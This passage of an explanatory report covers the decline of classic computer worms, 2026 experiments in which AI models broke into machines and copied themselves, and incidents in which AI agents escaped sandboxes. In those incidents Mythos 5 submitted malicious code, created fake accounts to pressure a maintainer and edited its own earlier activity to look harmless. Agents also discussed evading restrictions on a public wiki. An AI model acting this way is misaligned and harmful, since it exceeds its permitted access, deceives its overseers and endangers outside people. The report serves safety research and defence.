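Many of the damage estimates are unreliable, and Halstead and Righetti think some are far too high. But they found no sign that the exaggeration changed over time, so the decline is probably real.

It began soon after Microsoft strengthened its defenses, partly in response to worms. Most of the early worms on the list spread by email and needed someone to open an attachment, and by 2004 Microsoft's filters were blocking over 90% of unwanted mail. Microsoft began releasing patches every month in 2003. In 2004, an update to Windows XP made automatic patching the default, which reportedly raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. The 90% figure may be optimistic, given how many computers lacked the Conficker patch. The update also turned on a firewall, which blocks connections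 that the computer did not request. Home routers increasingly blocked these connections too. Later versions of Windows made buffer overflows harder to exploit, partly by placing programs at unpredictable locations in memory.

As a result, worms took more work to write. One study estimated that ILOVEYOU, an email worm of 2000, took two weeks of one person's time, and that Sasser, released in 2004, took two months. Halstead and Righetti think that WannaCry and NotPetya each needed at least a year of work by someone with the skill of a government hacker.

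Attackers' motives changed as well. Many early worm writers wanted to cause disruption or show off, but criminals looking for money usually do better by staying unnoticed. Conficker attracted so much attention that its owners reportedly considered it too risky to use. WannaCry collected only about $250,000 in ransom. The year before, North Korean hackers had stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. A ransomware gang that picks its victims can negotiate with each one and is less likely to infect companies in the country that shelters it.

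Better defenses are the more likely reason that amateurs no longer succeed with destructive worms. The change in motives doesn't explain why they stopped, since most people who released such worms before 2005 were not after money, and plenty of people would still release one for fun or for a cause. Two huge worms appeared in 2017 within three months of the NSA tool becoming public, which suggests that defenses had been holding worms back. But criminals had the same tool, and some used it to install software that quietly mined cryptocurrency. A preference for quiet profit seems to have influenced them more than any lack of ability.

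In 2016 the Mirai worm infected hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras and home routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Many of these devices had no automatic updates, and their owners rarely changed the passwords. Worms thus continued to spread where the defenses that protected Windows were missing. Defense is probably the main reason amateur worms disappeared from ordinary computers, and motives explain much of the restraint among professional criminals. Governments can write such worms but rarely release them, probably mostly because they fear retaliation and damage to their own side.

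### A fixed set of ways in

All these worms could enter computers only by the routes their creators had programmed. For each of the four main worms, a patch for the central flaw it exploited was available before the worm appeared.

| Worm | Ways in | Time from patch to worm |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | One flaw in SQL Server | 6 months |
| Conficker | One flaw in Windows; later also weak passwords and USB drives | 4 weeks |
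| WannaCry | One flaw in Windows | 2 months |
| NotPetya | The same flaw, stolen passwords and a software update | 3½ months |

A single patch would have stopped even a polymorphic worm, because polymorphism disguises the worm's code but every copy still has to exploit the same flaw. A patched computer stays protected against attacks through that flaw, much as people who have had measles stay immune to it.

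Patches can't block every way a worm spreads. NotPetya used stolen passwords to get into patched computers, and an attacker who finds a flaw before the software company does can use it while no patch exists. Such flaws are hard to find in widely used software, especially flaws that let a worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. Halstead and Righetti consider this difficulty the main obstacle to a new WannaCry, and worry that AI could remove it.

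A conventional worm can exploit only the flaws its author has found. Conficker could not spread by USB drive until its author released a new version, more than five weeks after the first. An AI worm could look for a different way into each computer it reached, and researchers built early examples in 2026.

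## AI worms in the experiments of 2026

An AI worm uses an AI model to choose its attacks. To run the model, the worm can carry the weights with it, download them again on each machine it infects, or rely on a copy running on another infected machine. Three research teams built and tested such worms in 2026, on machines they had set up for the experiments. All three told the AI to spread, so they measured whether a model can do so when instructed, not whether it would try by itself.

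### From separate skills to self-copying

To copy itself, an AI agent has to gain access to another computer, move its weights there, install the software that runs them and keep the copy running. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a benchmark that tests each of these skills separately. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, summarizes the results in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. With ten tries at each task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of 20 groups of tasks.

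That standard is lenient, because a model can meet it with only a 7% chance of success on each try. Scores on separate tasks are also weak evidence of whether a model can complete them all in a row. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at each of five steps completes all five only 33% of the time.

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process in the same year. An open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, made a working copy of itself in 70% of trials, but it already had access to the machine it copied itself to. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an essay on an earlier paper by the Fudan group, accepts that the system in that paper really copied itself and adjusted when it ran into errors, but says it fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

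Evidence on whether models would copy themselves unprompted is mixed. The AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. But in a 2025 study that put models under pressure while they managed a cluster of servers, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves.

### Palisade's test of breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Palisade tested breaking in and copying together. Each run used two simulated computers, one running the agent and the other running a small website with a single planted security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, take over the second computer and install a complete AI model there without human help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

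The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B because they could not copy their own, which stay on their developers' servers.

| Model | Released | Weights installed | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
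| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

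These rates are rough because there were so few runs, and the true rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. The table also leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. When refusals are counted, it made a working copy in only 15% of its runs, and Qwen3.5-122B did so in 7%. Excluding refusals still makes sense for judging ability, at least for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

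The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months came almost entirely from better copying rather than better hacking, since all three Claude models took full control of the target in nearly every run. Opus 4 moved the weights across in only 8 of its 36 runs and got 2 copies working, while Opus 4.6 moved them in 35 and got 29 working. The planted flaws were easy to exploit, so the test is a better measure of the ability to install AI models than of the ability to break into well-defended computers.

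Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. The researchers rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put a different security flaw on each of the last three. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first server and left it alone. It broke into the second server and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same on the third server, and the third server's copy did the same on the fourth. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each on average. The last one was working when the researchers ended the test.

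One successful chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would work. In a separate test, the researchers restarted the larger Qwen3.5-122B at each step. It produced a working copy in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The decline doesn't necessarily mean the copies were getting worse, because each step had a different security flaw and every copy had the same weights.

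### The Toronto worm

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm on something closer to a company's network. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, set up 33 simulated computers, including servers, workstations and smart devices. Each had at least one weakness common in real companies, such as an unpatched program or a poorly protected password. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from one machine and left it alone for seven days. The worm started with no information about the network.

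It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-center GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. Models of this size tend to lose track of long tasks and repeat attacks that already failed, so the team ran the model inside ordinary software that divided the work into phases, kept notes and gave the model only the information it needed at each point. Ready-made tools handled routine jobs such as moving files.

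Only five of the 33 computers were set up as GPU machines. On the others, the worm installed its control software and sent its queries to a model running elsewhere. Copies of the worm also shared the passwords they found.

On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 computers in a week, or 70% of the network, and started working copies on 20.4 of them. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. The totals for all 15 runs show where it failed:

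| Stage | Attempts that got this far | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a computer | 954 | 100% |
| Found the planted weakness | 785 | 82% |
| Took full control | 346 | 36% |
| Started a working copy | 306 | 32% |

When an attempt failed after the worm had found the weakness, the model had usually chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. A failure did little more than delay the worm, because another copy could try the same computer later. With a 32% success rate, at least one of six independent attempts would succeed about 90% of the time. In practice, some computers were much harder to infect than others, and several usually remained uninfected for the whole week.

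Three of the computers had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control of them in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. The researchers had added published descriptions of the flaws to a library the worm could search, so it did not have to discover them itself. For two of the three, one document with public instructions was enough. Still, a worm that can use a flaw soon after publication leaves companies less time to install the patch than the two months they had before WannaCry.

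The worm sometimes rewrote its own program after an attack failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. In some cases it did this to get around security controls on the computer it was using. Guan and colleagues had put the barriers around the experiment outside the simulated computers, where the worm could not change them. They also checked each infection independently, because the worm could have altered its own logs. Anyone investigating a real outbreak would have the same problem with records from infected machines.

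The worm took about five days to reach half the network. It added roughly three computers a day at first, then slowed down. The simple growth model predicts that growth will speed up at the start, as each new copy begins attacking other computers. One possible reason it did not speed up is that all the copies shared the same pool of GPUs, so extra copies added little to the total amount of thinking they could do.

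The team had 30 GPUs and ran several experiments at once, so in the main runs the worm used that shared pool and did not have to install its model on the GPU machines it captured. In a separate test, it successfully installed the model in 22 of 32 attempts. A real worm that started with a single GPU might therefore spread more slowly.

### Anthropic's TV boxes

The Palisade and Toronto worms both depended on data-center GPUs, which most households and offices don't have. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of whether small models could spread through cheap devices instead.

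The researchers began by buying 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion weights, so they split the model into pieces and ran one piece on each box. People set this up by hand, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 量子位.

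The model worked, but very slowly. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that it generated 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes. The Toronto worm queried its model hundreds of times for each target. If a worm on TV boxes needed 300 answers of 500 tokens each (an invented but plausible figure), generating them would take about four and a half days. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to double in number every few days.

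A second test looked at installation, which is difficult because different devices need different software. A model with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware it tried. Small models also did better when earlier copies left them notes. Their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, without any retraining. Unlike a virus, which passes on only its genes, these copies could pass on what they had learned about a particular device.

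The third test came closest to a worm. Anthropic set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and told several models to spread across them. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. According to 量子位, it reached seven in the fifth, and it was installing a model with 8 billion weights, not copying itself. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order, so small models like the one GLM-5.2 installed could not reliably keep spreading without a large one.

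Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Passing the test would still fall short of spreading through real devices. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," they write.

### What the tests left out

All three teams made the targets easier than real ones, though in different ways.

| | Palisade | Toronto | Anthropic |
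|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Websites with one easy flaw each | 33 computers, all vulnerable | 8 emulated devices with no login |
| Finding targets | Researchers named the target | Worm searched a small network | Worm searched a small network |
| Hardware for the model | One or two data-center GPUs | One data-center GPU, from a shared pool | Cloud computers imitating cheap devices |
| Measured or expected speed | About 54 minutes per copy | Half the network in 5 days | Doubling in days |

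On a real network, many computers would have no weakness that the worm could use. If only one in ten had one, and the worm spent as long on each of the others before giving up, it would need around 50 days instead of five to capture as many machines. A quick scan might let it skip some of the computers it couldn't break into. The Toronto network was also flat, meaning that every computer could reach every other, whereas many companies divide their networks so that an intruder on a receptionist's computer can't connect to the payroll server.

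The Toronto and Palisade targets had no defenders either. Nobody was watching the Toronto network, and it had no antivirus software or active firewall. The worm made about 64 attempts in a typical run and did nothing to hide them. A monitoring system with an independent 5% chance of noticing each attempt would have noticed at least one about 96% of the time. The researchers deliberately left out methods of concealment, so a criminal's version would be harder to spot. No published test of this worm has included monitoring or concealment, so these results don't show whether a monitoring system would detect a version that hid its attempts.

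The worms could also reach machines with suitable hardware. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end GPUs. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one, and might fit on the best gaming computers. Palisade's researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and easy to break into, and their figure of 54 minutes per copy doesn't include the time spent searching for them.

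Most devices can run only much weaker models. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion weights on the small computer that controls the lights in his house, and gave it a list of three devices it could use. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one evening's experiment with a very small model, but a worm that made such mistakes would not spread far.

Large numbers of devices make up for some of this weakness. Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet, once controlled more than 2 million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, they could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma 4, which at the measured speed would produce a total of about 52,000 tokens a second. 量子位 puts the total at 80,000, which it equates with 40 high-end GPUs. Either figure is low for 2 million devices, and each copy would run very slowly.

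### How new is the threat?

Some critics think the experiments prove less than the headlines suggested. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target devices required no password. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed", Nolan reports. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly made a similar complaint about Palisade's targets, comparing them to soft jelly.

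The researchers concede much of this. Anthropic described its tests as simplified, with some security steps removed, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman treat their results as an upper limit because the devices had no login. Palisade responds that its main contribution is the copying, and that other work shows AI models getting better at breaking in.

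Kurtzer's point about the instructions matters for rogue AI but much less for crime, since a criminal could give a model the same instructions. His point about passwords is stronger, because a test on poorly protected machines can't show how often a worm would get into well-protected ones. But many real devices are also poorly protected, as Kimwolf's 2 million victims show.

Other experts doubt that AI models can move around unnoticed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, they say that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. One of them adds that the most powerful models need far too many resources to spread this way. Palisade replies that large transfers are routine at organizations that work with AI, which are also the ones with GPUs. The objection applies less to small models,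 since a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, roughly the size of a film.

Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Worms have copied themselves for decades, and criminals already control millions of TV boxes without any AI. Zhou and Freeman think AI worms differ because they can work out what to do on an unfamiliar device, where ordinary malware fails. The Toronto results support this, since one worm broke into Linux, Windows and smart devices without a prepared attack for each. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* called the Toronto study a "wake-up call".

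Outsiders can't yet check all of the Toronto team's work, because the team withheld parts of the worm's design so that nobody could rebuild it from the paper. The team plans to give vetted researchers access. Palisade published its code and records.

### Patches and speed

A patch for one flaw would have stopped Slammer. In the Toronto run that Guan and colleagues describe in most detail, the worm captured 27 computers, using a different weakness or combination of weaknesses on each. A patch for any one of them would have protected one computer and left the other 26 exposed. Several of the weaknesses, such as poor passwords and careless settings, were not software flaws, so no company could have issued a patch for them. Each fix still makes it harder for the worm to spread, but an owner now has to fix nearly all of the weaknesses to stop the worm.

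AI worms are far slower than Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Palisade's model took about 54 minutes to make a copy, even when it already had a target. If "days" in Anthropic's estimate means three days, its worm would take about 30,000 times as long to double as Slammer did. Starting from one device, it would need about nine weeks to reach 2 million, even if it never ran short of targets. People could respond in that time, though faster chips and more efficient models would shorten it.

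The doubling time is the same as in the COVID-19 example, so defenders would again have to clean or disconnect about one in five infected devices every day. A company with a security team might manage that on its own network. Owners of cheap TV boxes would probably be as slow as owners of computers infected with Conficker were, since many of the boxes never receive security updates and show no sign of infection.

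## What stopped AI agents that overstepped in 2026

In 2026, several AI agents attacked real computers or people that nobody had asked them to attack. Companies and testers controlled these agents and could switch them off, so the agents were not rogue AI in this report's sense. How soon they stopped depended mostly on when somebody noticed the attacks.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The attack involved 700 of these agents.

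OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and adopted new rules, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. Monitoring tools had to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff couldn't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they had to pause the run. An agent could continue for up to an hour after the first warning sign, about as long as Palisade's test worm took to make one copy of itself.

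The next incident came on September 20, when an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI permanently stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. ChatGPT stayed online. The company considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

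TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The 18 minutes are therefore the time it took to alert people, not to stop the model.

In its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model reached the internet even after the security upgrades that followed the Hugging Face attack, but monitoring did detect it this time.

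OpenAI then added blocking controls at two independent layers, 北京商报 reports. The company also planned a new training run with extra measures to keep the model to its assigned task, although the model's training already penalized such escapes.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 trials in which AI agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The testers gave the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to find out the most the models could do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

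In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. But its *Incident Report* says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

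The unsanctioned activity took place between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The agents may have had up to three days before anyone noticed, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

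Ending the runs didn't undo everything. One agent had left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The institute needed help from GitHub, the platform that hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there.

### Replays and newer models

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether this mistake explained the attack, as reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, software replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue.

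When the researchers added about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it still attacked every time when they added 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Its correct answers about harm were therefore poor evidence of what it would do. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people.

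Järviniemi and colleagues suspect what they call motivated reasoning, because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to carry on. For example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

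They then ran eight models through 100 invented security challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
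| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 might well attack more often if it were more capable or the obstacles were smaller. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote that its tool outputs were fake.

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more exercises in good behavior reduced biased reasoning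 on a separate test. But if the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test, they may behave differently when they don't suspect one.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's replica of a similar incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, and Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time. Neither set of figures shows how often models would do this in ordinary use.

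### Anthropic's late discoveries

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models wrote and did. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident that had occurred in January.

In all four cases, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and nobody seems to have intervened during them.

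These incidents did real damage, unlike the institute's test. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

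An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped once it identified the accounts as real. It may have stopped by luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript. 北京商报 reports that two affected companies had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

Two weeks after disclosing the first three incidents, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering February to July. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological safeguards that it had not noticed for eleven months.

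The company has since tested its newer monitors on the three incidents it studied in depth. The monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Defenders who rely on an agent's account of what it is doing can therefore be misled by its mistakes or excuses.

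### Control of the hardware

The delay before anyone noticed ranged from minutes to months.

| Incident | Delay before people noticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | 18 minutes | Monitor for model misbehavior |
| AISI, July | Up to 3 days | General security monitoring |
| Anthropic, January | About 7 months | Search of old transcripts |

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. The September incident fits his view, since OpenAI had monitoring and noticed the problem quickly, but one case is weak evidence.

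Once the operators noticed, they had close to a monopoly on force. They could end a run without a warrant or anyone else's permission, and the agent had no way to stop them. The company that made the model, Anthropic, could presumably also have cut off the institute's access to Mythos 5, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. This power lasts only while the system stays on machines the operator controls and the off switch works.

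Over six weeks, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki, including ideas for getting around restrictions, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that when the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in June, one agent made a backup page designed to survive longer. The administrator had no way to switch off the agents. Outside researchers made the case public in September.

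Defenders would be in a similar position if a rogue copy were running on a rented or hijacked computer. They would have to trace the machine and persuade or compel its owner to act, perhaps through a foreign court. A hosting company that shelters criminals might refuse, and the copy could move to another machine during the dispute. If the copy had its own weights, its developer could not cut it off remotely. Investigators would also probably lack the transcripts that Anthropic and the institute used to work out what had happened.

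Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders find 25% of the copies each day and each copy makes 0.20 new ones a day. On their own machines, defenders can remove every copy they find, so the daily removal rate *d* is 0.25 and the population shrinks. If the copies are on other people's machines and only 40% of the owners cooperate, *d* falls to 0.10 and the population doubles every week, even though defenders find the same share of copies. Similarly, Mexico's government could hold Ovidio Guzmán in Mexico City but not in Culiacán in 2019.

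Even if a rogue agent is easy to remove, its operator has to be willing to remove it. A company might hesitate to stop an expensive training run over an ambiguous alert, so OpenAI's August rule required a pause unless staff could show that the alert was false. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

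### Incidents nobody caught

METR examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without people knowing.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. A list of known incidents can't show how many others there were. If defenders catch each incident with probability *p*, the expected number they miss is roughly

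missed ≈ caught × (1 − p) / p

Four caught incidents would imply one missed incident if 80% of incidents were caught, and 36 if 10% were. We can't tell from the four incidents alone which rate is closer to the truth.

A second search can help estimate how many incidents are still missing. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If the two catches are independent, the total is roughly the first catch times the second, divided by the overlap. After its first search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If the original three count as the first catch, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, so none would be missing.

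But the two searches were not independent, because both used AI to look for similar signs and could have missed the same kind of incident. The numbers are also tiny. Still, the second search covered so many transcripts that it is good evidence that Anthropic's records contain few other incidents like these four. It provides little evidence about other companies, or about activity that never entered those records.

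The incidents that defenders catch may also be unusual. The institute's alert went off because an agent used an anonymity network, and an agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might not have triggered it. But all these security tests ran without safeguards that public versions of the models have, so they probably produced more misconduct than ordinary use would. Anthropic also found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or were trying to evade oversight. An agent trying to hide would be harder to catch, so catching these agents is weak evidence that the same monitoring would work against it.

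## Claude Mythos and giving defenders the stronger model first

Monitoring catches an attack after it has started, but defenders can also fix weaknesses before an attacker uses them. In spring 2026 Anthropic tried to help them do this by giving selected organizations a model that attackers could not get. It wanted to preserve the defenders' capability edge long enough for them to repair the most important software.

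### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, because it could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners that got access instead, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that the company added about 150 more organizations in June.

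The model soon found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. But Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found it a step up from earlier ones, according to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Both could be right, because finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack (an exploit) are different skills. Ho's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles the public evidence for the research group Epoch AI. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, Mythos Preview was about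 seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, on tests that mostly measure building exploits. Few tests measure finding flaws separately.

### Many flaws found, few fixed

Anthropic reported that by May 22 it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had helped it find in a single version of its Firefox browser. In all of April it fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) partly credits better techniques for directing the models and filtering their output.

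Open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain, has been slower to benefit. Anthropic used its models to scan more than 1,000 such projects and keeps a public count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded an early version of the count, which Anthropic last updated on November 2.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
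|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Human labor limits how quickly flaws get fixed. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without this check. Maintainers therefore have to weed out false alarms as well as write fixes, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

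Between the two dates, maintainers each day received about 21 reports and patched about three flaws. At that rate, the backlog alone would take nearly four years to clear. The true backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are false alarms and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

Garrity (2026) independently checked the records for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard also listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity still considers AI very useful for finding flaws. His figures suggest the backlog is less dangerous than Claude's ratings imply, but they don't explain why so little of it is fixed.

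Companies that own their code can move much faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic tool used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### From withholding a model to restricting its use

Anthropic no longer completely withholds its strongest model from the public. In June it released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. In November it did the same with version 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, safeguards block or limit Fable's work in risky areas, while vetted security teams and biology researchers can apply to use Mythos. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview did, so more defenders can afford it.

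Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 finds flaws better than its predecessor and tries to leave its test environment less often. The second improvement also matters to defenders, because Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders during a security test.

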